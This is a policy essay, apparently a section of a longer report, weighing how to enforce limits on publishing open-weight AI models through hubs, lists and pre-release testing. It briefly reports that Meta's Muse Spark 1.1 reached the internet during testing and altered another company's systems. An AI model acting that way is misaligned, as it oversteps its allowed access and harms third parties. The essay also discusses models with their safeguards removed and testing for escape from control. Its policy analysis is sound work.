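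Critics could therefore predict harm to people the bill didn't regulate. If Meta were held responsible for what strangers did with its weights, it might stop publishing them, and everyone who built on Meta's models would lose the starting point for their work. The *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto, whose signatories included heads of AI companies, warned of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Mozilla (2024), writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to keep it from harming the open-source community.

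Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the prediction about Meta was never tested. He objected that the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, but EPIC, a privacy organisation, describes it as a pared-down version, so developers' behaviour under it is weak evidence of what they would have done under SB 1047.

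Lawmakers also change draft rules in response to warnings, which makes the warnings hard to check afterwards. Wiener had already amended SB 1047 so that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled. The Python Software Foundation warned in 2023 that a draft EU cybersecurity law could make it impossible in practice to keep offering Python to the European public. The final Cyber Resilience Act exempted much non-commercial open-source work and created lighter duties for organisations that support it. Python stayed available, but that doesn't show the warning about the draft was wrong.

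### The July 2026 letter and the companies behind it

The industry letter of July 2026 contains the broadest recent prediction. It began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, according to Fortune (2026), and had more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories compare open weights with the early open-source software movement and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They mainly predict that development would move abroad. They don't estimate how many developers would leave or stop publishing, or discuss rules for hosts.

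Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Sellers of chips and computing favour open weights, while closed laboratories are more sceptical. Google and OpenAI are exceptions, as both sell mostly closed models but signed within days, after their absence had attracted attention. Non-profits such as EleutherAI signed too. A long list of companies is weak evidence about volunteers, whose costs and motives are different.

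Techdirt (2026), a technology-policy site, accepts that safety testing is important but expects a legal requirement to become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage. Smaller developers would then stop publishing because of the cost, even if they did not fear punishment. David Sacks and other critics quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) make a similar prediction. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) predicts that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and hand leadership in open models to other countries. Truth on the Market expects a ban to burden experimentation and safety research.

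None of these predictions includes a measured effect on publishing. Techdirt's is the easiest to check in principle, because one could compare the cost of a test with a developer's budget. If a test cost $20,000, it would stop almost every volunteer from publishing, but hardly any company that had spent $50 million on training. The effect would then depend on whether the rule required volunteers to take the test.

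### Anthropic's reply, and equal rules for open models

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and has welcomed industry proposals to fully exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia.

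That exemption answers much of Techdirt's objection. A volunteer who adapts a small model would not have to pay for a test. She could still be left without a model to adapt if the parent model failed its test and its developer withheld it. A liable hub would also need a way to recognise exempt models, and might ask her to prove that hers was exempt. Anthropic adds that testing would have to be global, with China's participation, to be effective. Until China took part, a hub enforcing the rule would have to refuse untested Chinese models, even harmless ones.

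Amodei also disputes the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly and a defence could take years to develop. Techdirt considers this fear-mongering, but only testing would settle the question.

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that open models should meet the same risk rules as closed ones, and uses Meta as an example. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet through an outside tester's misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt it from the tests a closed model would face.

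If Muse Spark 1.2 failed such a test and Meta kept it private, there would be one fewer open model. An industry critic might count it as a lost release, but in MacCarthy's view the rule would have worked. A count of unreleased models therefore can't measure the chilling effect unless somebody also determines which of them the rule would have allowed.

### What studies of chilling effects have found

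Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, ran two of the best-known studies of online chilling effects. For *Chilling Effects* (2016), he collected monthly view counts from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. In June 2013, the press published Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views of the articles fell suddenly, by roughly 20 to 30% depending on the calculation, and the earlier upward trend reversed. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation.

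Reading these articles was lawful, so the fall is good evidence that people give up lawful activity when they think somebody may be watching. But the size of the fall doesn't carry over to publishing models. Reading an encyclopedia article is private and takes a minute, and people can easily read something else. Someone who has spent three months training a model has more reason to go ahead and publish it, but does so under an account name that a regulator can look up.

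In a survey published in 2017, Penney asked more than 1,200 American adults how they would react to several hypothetical situations, including government surveillance, corporate surveillance, a law against online bullying, and a legal notice modelled on copyright takedowns. Personally received notices and government surveillance consistently had the greatest effect. Some respondents also said they would be more careful if someone in their social network received a notice. Women and younger people were more easily deterred and less likely to defend themselves.

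The copyright scenario most closely resembles a release limit enforced through hubs, because the threat reaches a person through an intermediary. If model developers react the same way, one removal notice could also discourage the uploader's friends. But the respondents were ordinary internet users predicting their own behaviour, and people often act differently in real situations.

The survey also found, however, that the law against online bullying appeared to make women more willing to share things, perhaps because they expected less abuse. A clear release limit with a safe harbour might similarly encourage publication by a cautious developer or a university whose legal department now refuses anything doubtful. A study that counted only the people who stopped publishing would miss this effect.

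### The Tornado Cash code

GitHub's handling of Tornado Cash shows how government action against one target can affect developers through their host. The service mixes cryptocurrency payments so that outsiders cannot easily trace them. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. The same day, GitHub took down the project's code and suspended the accounts of several contributors.

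Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in teaching, published a copy on GitHub two weeks later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation represented him, and GitHub left his copy up. On 13 September the Treasury clarified that the sanctions did not forbid Americans from copying, discussing or publishing the code. GitHub restored the original project about nine days later, some six weeks after removing it.

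The removal had gone further than the sanctions required, by the Treasury's own interpretation. Developers lost accounts over code that was lawful to publish, so it is reasonable for a volunteer to fear the same on a model hub. But the code survived because a professor with free legal help was willing to test the rule, and because the Treasury answered a question it could have answered in August.

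It is much harder to tell whether other developers of privacy software gave up. Two days after the sanctions, Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the Tornado Cash developers, and a court later sentenced him to more than five years in prison for money laundering. American prosecutors charged two other developers in 2023. Anyone who abandoned a similar project could have feared prison rather than being removed from GitHub. Cryptocurrency prices had also crashed earlier in 2022, which gave many projects a financial reason to close.

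### Meta's models in Europe

Meta is the clearest case of a large company withholding open weights and blaming regulation. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, citing the "unpredictable nature" of the regulatory environment there. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, the licence for the two models that could interpret images gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based there, though they could still use the text-only models.

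The main dispute was about privacy law. Meta wanted to train models on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts, but had paused the plan in June at the request of Ireland's data-protection regulator. Meta intended to release the same models in Britain, whose privacy law was nearly identical, and complained that European regulators took longer to say what the law meant. This fits the idea that an unclear rule can discourage publication more than a strict one.

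Another plausible explanation is that Meta withheld the model as a lobbying tactic. It was lobbying for changes at the time, and that September its chief executive signed an open letter asking Europe for more regulatory certainty. Withholding an attractive model put pressure on the regulators whether or not Meta feared them, and an outsider can't tell from the licence which motive it had.

Llama 4, published in April 2025, carried a similar restriction, although Meta announced that month that it would start training on European posts. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea from licences for some of its Hunyuan models. In all these cases the company kept publishing for the rest of the world. Europeans lost the legal right to use the models, but the files remained easy to copy.

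Meta has since kept some leading models closed everywhere, including Muse Spark 1.1. No American rule required this, and the company plans to publish the next version. Companies also change their minds about openness for commercial reasons, so if a developer withholds a model after a new law passes, the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the cause.

### What upload counts can show

Hugging Face's model totals show no obvious slowdown in growth after recent laws. The hub passed 1 million models in late September 2024 and 2 million about 11 months later, a gain of roughly 3,000 a day. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The hub gained about 2,800 models a day between then and July 2026, and nearly 3,000 a day in November 2026, after SB 1000 had taken effect.

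These numbers rule out a general collapse in publishing, but substantial harm could still go undetected. Most uploads are small derivatives that the European duties barely affect. Suppose the hub receives an average of 3,000 uploads a day, and the daily number typically varies by 300. If a law discouraged 30 uploads a day, the drop would be smaller than the margin of error of even a 90-day average, which is about 300/√90, or 32. Counting files also gives a frontier model the same weight as a student's exercise.

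California's rule allows a better test because it covers image, video and audio models but not text models. Researchers could compare uploads of the two groups before and after 1 January 2027. Suppose image uploads fall from 400 a day to 340 while text uploads grow by 5%. Without the rule, image uploads would probably also have grown by 5%, to 420, so the estimated loss is 80 uploads a day.

Those 80 models would be missing for several reasons. The hub's records might show that it refused 20. Matching fingerprints might reveal another 25 on other sites. Interviews might suggest that the developers of 15 knew their models broke the rule and chose not to comply. That would leave 20 permitted models that developers gave up, about 5% of the expected number. Interviewers would then have to ask whether fear or paperwork was the reason, and people may not answer truthfully if they think the regulator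 will read the results.

The dates could also help separate the effect of the hosts' duty from that of the developers' own duties. SB 1000 extended the disclosure duty to small developers on 30 September 2026, and the duty on hosts begins three months later. If publishing fell in October, that would suggest developers were reacting to their own liability, while a further fall in January would point to hubs and their upload terms. The separation won't be clean, because some developers may hurry to publish in December, many won't have heard of SB 1000 until a hub's form mentions it, and a hub may change its terms early.

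Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind for AI models, and nobody could yet have done one for California's hosting duty. Hugging Face could make such a study much easier by recording how many people start an upload and abandon it at each question on the form. Those records would still miss developers who heard about the rule and never opened the page.

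## Comparing enforcement designs by their cost and the risk they remove

Enforcing a release limit through intermediaries is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. Let R be the harm expected each year from free distribution of prohibited models, counting only harm that people could not do with permitted ones. Let d be the share of that harm that enforcement prevents after some users turn to other sources, and let C be the total yearly cost. Enforcement passes the break-even test if

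d × R > C.

Suppose a hub with 3 million models wrongly blocks 30,000 of them, about what a 1% false-positive rate would produce. If each would have been worth $500 a year to the public, the loss is $15 million a year. Another $10 million for compliance brings the total cost, C, to $25 million. If enforcement prevents 10% of the harm, then R, the harm expected without enforcement, must exceed $250 million a year for the benefit to exceed the cost.

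The table shows how high R must be for other values of d and other numbers of wrongly blocked models. Its last row uses PickleScan's false-positive rate.

| Models wrongly blocked | C | R needed if d = 1% | R needed if d = 10% | R needed if d = 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | $10.15 million | $1.0 billion | $102 million | $20 million |
| 30,000 | $25 million | $2.5 billion | $250 million | $50 million |
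| 861,000 | $440.5 million | $44 billion | $4.4 billion | $881 million |

Cutting the number of wrongly blocked models from 30,000 to 300 lowers the required R by only 59%, because the compliance cost remains. If d falls from 10% to 1%, the required R rises tenfold.

### What the sum leaves out

The $25 million does not include delayed research, the power that large hubs gain, or models that developers never publish. An economist could estimate some of these costs, such as the salaries of researchers who wait for access. But nobody has a defensible figure for the cost of a safety method arriving two years late, or of one company controlling which models most people can find.

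A legislator can account for these losses by asking how large they would have to be to change the answer. If R is $1 billion and d is 10%, enforcement prevents $100 million of harm, for a net benefit of $75 million after the priced costs. The legislator would then judge whether the unpriced losses exceed $75 million a year. Some of them could outlast the rule, since a hub that gained its position because smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply might keep it after repeal.

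R is just as hard to estimate. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the security company 10a Labs, reports that a search of GitHub found 1,643 applications built on models with their safeguards removed. It classes 411 of these applications as explicitly malicious. A language model did the sorting without human checks, and the number of malicious applications doesn't measure how much damage people did with them.

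A small chance of catastrophe can dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses a freely distributed prohibited model to cause $1 trillion of harm. This adds $1 billion to R, so at a d of 10% enforcement would prevent $100 million of expected harm, four times its cost. The break-even chance is 1 in 4,000. An estimate of such a chance could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to change whether enforcement is worth its cost.

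Özcan and colleagues note that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10 each year, there would be an 81% chance of seeing none in two years.

However, a person determined enough to cause a catastrophe is unlikely to give up because one hub has deleted a file. The test should therefore use a separate d for each kind of harm. Suppose enforcement prevents 30% of the $200 million of harm that casual misuse causes each year, but only 1% of the $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm. The benefits are $60 million and $10 million. Enforcement still passes the test, but mostly because it reduces casual misuse.

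A regulator also has to apply the test to the whole set of prohibited models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for governments, warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. If fifteen models each add $20 million to R, they add $300 million together, which exceeds the $250 million threshold even though each model alone is far below it.

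### Whether removal reduces use or moves it

The value of d depends partly on how many copies exist when enforcement begins. Copies can spread quickly, as they did when Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. By early March 2026, 10a Labs had found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, and 8,164 compressed versions of such models, or about 2.4 for each original. The compressed versions usually came from people other than the original's creator. One of the most active accounts posting them later disappeared from the hub. 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

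Three accounts published 52% of the compressed versions. 10a Labs concludes that acting against a few such accounts would affect more of the supply than acting against the original makers. This may be true at first, but others could take over the work, and the data can't show how quickly.

Convenience also seems to matter. New applications using these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated at about the time a catalogue that made models easy to install was maturing, before the supply of altered models jumped. If application developers mostly use what is easy to get, removing a model from the main sites could deter many of them from using it, even though copies remain elsewhere.

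Evidence from other parts of the internet is less encouraging. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A week later one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other forums, using activity in each forum's other sexual content sections to estimate how active its deepfake section would otherwise have been. One forum had 737 more posts a week than expected, along with 111 newly active contributors. On another, posts tagged as AI-generated increased, but posts tagged as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly.

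Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved instead of stopping. Their evidence that activity rose is stronger than their evidence that the closure caused the rise. An earlier count found fewer than 50,000 posts on the closed site, which had operated for about seven years, so its users alone probably do not explain 737 extra posts a week on a single forum. That forum's activity also began to rise in March, before the vote. Better image generators may have attracted new people, and the comparison with other sexual content would not correct for this. Still, the study gives no sign that the closure and the new law reduced activity on the remaining forums.

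Police action against services that knock websites offline for a fee provides a better estimate of d. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked what happened after police seized the web addresses of 48 such services in December 2022. Just over half returned, typically within a day, but they attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had almost no effect on attacks.

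A 30% fall that lasts six weeks prevents about 3.5% of a year's attacks, and even that estimate may be too high because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Someone who looked only at visits to the returning services might have estimated d at above 80%. Vu and colleagues think a smaller and more committed group of users remained after the first round.

The comparison with model weights is imperfect. Police can seize an attack service again, while a downloaded model keeps working without its supplier, so d might be lower for models. But running a large model takes expensive hardware, while attack services cost a few dollars a month, so more people might give up on the model.

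Committed groups can also move together. After internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, its users mostly moved to the forum's other addresses and Telegram channels rather than to a rival forum, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023). A developer with loyal followers could probably take them to another site, as Civitai's users took their banned models to Hugging Face.

A high removal rate also does not imply a high d. *Movie Pirates of the Caribbean* (Ibosiola, Steer and colleagues, 2018) found that 84% of copyright notices to illegal streaming hosts led to removal, but the senders targeted only small parts of the system.

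For models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removal by hosting platforms "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", but says that motivated people can still get copies. This and the evidence on attack services suggest that d is perhaps a few per cent for determined users and much higher for casual users. No published study appears to have measured either figure for model weights.

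### Three regimes for hosts

A government could hold hosts strictly liable for every prohibited model, require removal after notice with a right of appeal, or publish a short list of prohibited files and protect hosts that follow it. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the mechanisms and evidence described above.

| | Strict host liability | Removal after notice, with appeal | Short public list with a safe harbour |
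|---|---|---|---|
| Overblocking | High | Medium; lower if only a regulator can send notices | Low |
| Loss to research | High | Medium; a model may be offline during an appeal | Low, except for listed models |
| Concentration of power | High | Medium | Low |
| Chilling effect | High | Medium | Low for most developers |
| Coverage of derivative models | Broad, but includes many harmless ones | Patchy | Narrow |

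Strict liability has the widest coverage because a hub that must pay for every prohibited file it hosts has a reason to search for renamed copies and undeclared descendants. It also leads to the loss of many harmless models and probably some small hubs.

Removal after notice leaves a prohibited model online until somebody complains, even though removal prevents the most harm when few people have copied the file. An appeal can correct a wrongful removal, but only if the uploader files one, and few people file counter-notices in copyright cases. Letting the host keep a disputed model online during the appeal would better protect harmless models, but it would also leave some dangerous ones up for longer.

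A short list doesn't cover most derivatives or any dangerous model that nobody has yet assessed, but a small hub can follow it as easily as a large one.

A legislator should compare each regime with the next cheaper one as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a list costs $60 million a year and prevents 8% of the annual harm, R, while strict liability costs $200 million and prevents 12%. The list is worthwhile once R exceeds $750 million. Strict liability is better than doing nothing once R exceeds about $1.67 billion, but it costs $140 million more than the list and prevents only another four percentage points of the harm, so it is better than the list only if R exceeds $3.5 billion. At an R of $2 billion, strict liability would have a net benefit of $40 million and the list $100 million.

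The $60 million in this example is from Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which estimates that this sum would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, a robust yearly capacity that included regular evaluations of Chinese models. The percentages are invented. If a catastrophe accounts for most of R, the two regimes' values of d may be closer than in this example, because the people most likely to cause one would look for models outside the hubs under either regime.

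### How a short list could work

The list would have to be precise enough for a hub to follow without judging any model. Each entry would give the file's fingerprint, the developer's name, the rule the model breaks and a summary of the test results. Hubs would compare every upload with the list and remove newly listed files within, say, 24 hours. In return, they would not be liable for hosting an unlisted file, even if it was listed later. A hub could then keep a doubtful model without legal risk, but it could still remove models or make them hard to find for its own reasons, unless separate neutrality duties prevented this.

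The body that keeps the list should be independent of the companies whose models it judges. It could let a developer respond before listing a model. In an emergency, it could list the model provisionally first, but the entry would lapse after 14 days unless the body confirmed it. Developers could appeal to a court. The First Amendment protections that Vagle recommends for licensing would suit a list too. Every entry could expire after two years unless the body renewed it, so that a limit written for today's most advanced models would not later cover ordinary research tools. The body could also approve research access to listed files.

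Publishing the list would let outsiders check for mistakes and political choices. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company removed models that imitated Xi singing but left similar ones of Joe Biden online. Outsiders can't check the White House testing framework in the same way because it is unpublished.

A public list draws attention to the most dangerous models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, avoids a similar problem by giving its fingerprints of known child abuse images only to approved organisations, but this means outsiders can't check the entries. Secrecy would achieve less for prominent AI models, because developers and reviewers already discuss their capabilities publicly.

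Keeping up with derivatives would be the hardest part. 10a Labs found that the number of models released with their safeguards removed rose from about 89 a month to 338 after a tool that automates the removal appeared in late 2025. If a rule prohibited all of these models, and each led to 2.4 compressed versions, the body would have to add about 1,150 files a month. A list confined to a few frontier models would need far fewer entries but would still miss some of their derivatives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing harmful models as an unsolved research problem. Until such tools exist, hubs could refer suspected derivatives to the body and keep their safe harbour while it decides.

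Particular models are already withdrawn informally, but this can be slow. In December 2023 David Thiel, a Stanford researcher, reported that a dataset used to train image generators contained child abuse images. He later called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an old version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for explicit imagery, stayed easily accessible until late August 2024, when its developer, Runway, removed it from Hugging Face. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained code. A listing body with a deadline could have acted months earlier.

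An article in Just Security also recommends a model-by-model approach to export controls. It argues that blanket controls would require identity checks that destroy open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Testing models before they reach the market

A listing body can act early only if somebody tests models before publication. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that sufficiently capable models, open or closed, be required to pass tests before entering the American market. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control, and the government could withdraw a model if later testing revealed a problem. A common standard would let in Chinese models that passed and make it harder to disguise protectionism as safety. The proposal notes that China already requires developers to submit models for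 screening before offering them to the public.

The proposal leaves open who would do the testing. One candidate is an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. The testing could also be done by auditors vetted by CAISI, or by an international agency whose results all governments would accept.

MacCarthy adds that tests would do little without a ban on the models that fail. He thinks a ban could work because American law reaches the main hubs and cloud providers, and because ordinary companies and users would not want a model they could get only through illicit channels. He compares a ban to gun and copyright laws, which governments enforce knowing that some people will break them. The main gap in his plan is models on servers outside American jurisdiction, and he proposes closing it by cooperating with China on a narrow set of shared dangers.

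Critics object that testing a model is pointless if users can later remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, but this doesn't explain how a test would protect anyone from an altered open model. Testers could answer the objection more directly by retraining the model as an attacker might and measuring what that version can do. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

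Testing can be quick. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, although the Commerce Department then held the results for months. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later, so a similar test could have been completed before the weights were public.

The official's plan is to test Chinese models, publish the results, turn them into standards and only then restrict hosting. The restrictions would mainly target cloud providers, coding platforms and business software companies. The Commerce Department could use the same powers it used in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software over the company's exposure to Russian law. Publishing evidence first would make a restriction look less arbitrary to allies and improve its chances of surviving in court.

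Besides dangerous capabilities, this plan's standards would cover hidden backdoors, resistance to manipulation and alignment with a foreign adversary's ideology. The official thinks no current Chinese model would come close to passing. A cloud provider might therefore have to drop a harmless translation model because it repeats Beijing's account of Tiananmen Square. Some buyers have good reasons to avoid such a model, but a release limit aimed at catastrophic misuse would not need to block it.

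Under any system of tested market access, developers can no longer publish first and answer objections later. A capable model, even a harmless one, stays off the market until it passes, and foreign developers may never apply. If 20 harmless large models stayed away and each would have been worth $5 million a year to American users, the loss would be $100 million, far more than the $15 million lost when a hub wrongly blocks 30,000 small models. Exempting small models would protect most volunteers but would not reduce the loss from large models.

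### Acting only where a company can see misuse

Truth on the Market rejects bans on model files and would enforce limits only at selected chokepoints, chiefly the companies that run models for customers. These companies may be the "least-cost avoiders", an economic term for those who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. They can see new accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of requests, while a hub cannot see how a model is used after it is downloaded. They can also cut off one abusive customer without taking the model away from everyone else.

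A president who used emergency economic powers to ban a free model file would also face a legal obstacle, the exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Truth on the Market therefore expects rules for services and transactions to survive legal challenges more easily than rules for files. It also argues that open models should remain available for defence, because billions of devices need cheap protection against attacks such as phishing.

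This approach would do the least damage to publication and research, since hubs could keep hosting everything. It would still give the largest cloud companies more work and more information about their customers, and it would not cover anyone who runs a model on their own machine. Most casual users would have to rent hardware to run a model with a trillion parameters, so the rule would cover them. But 41% of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops.
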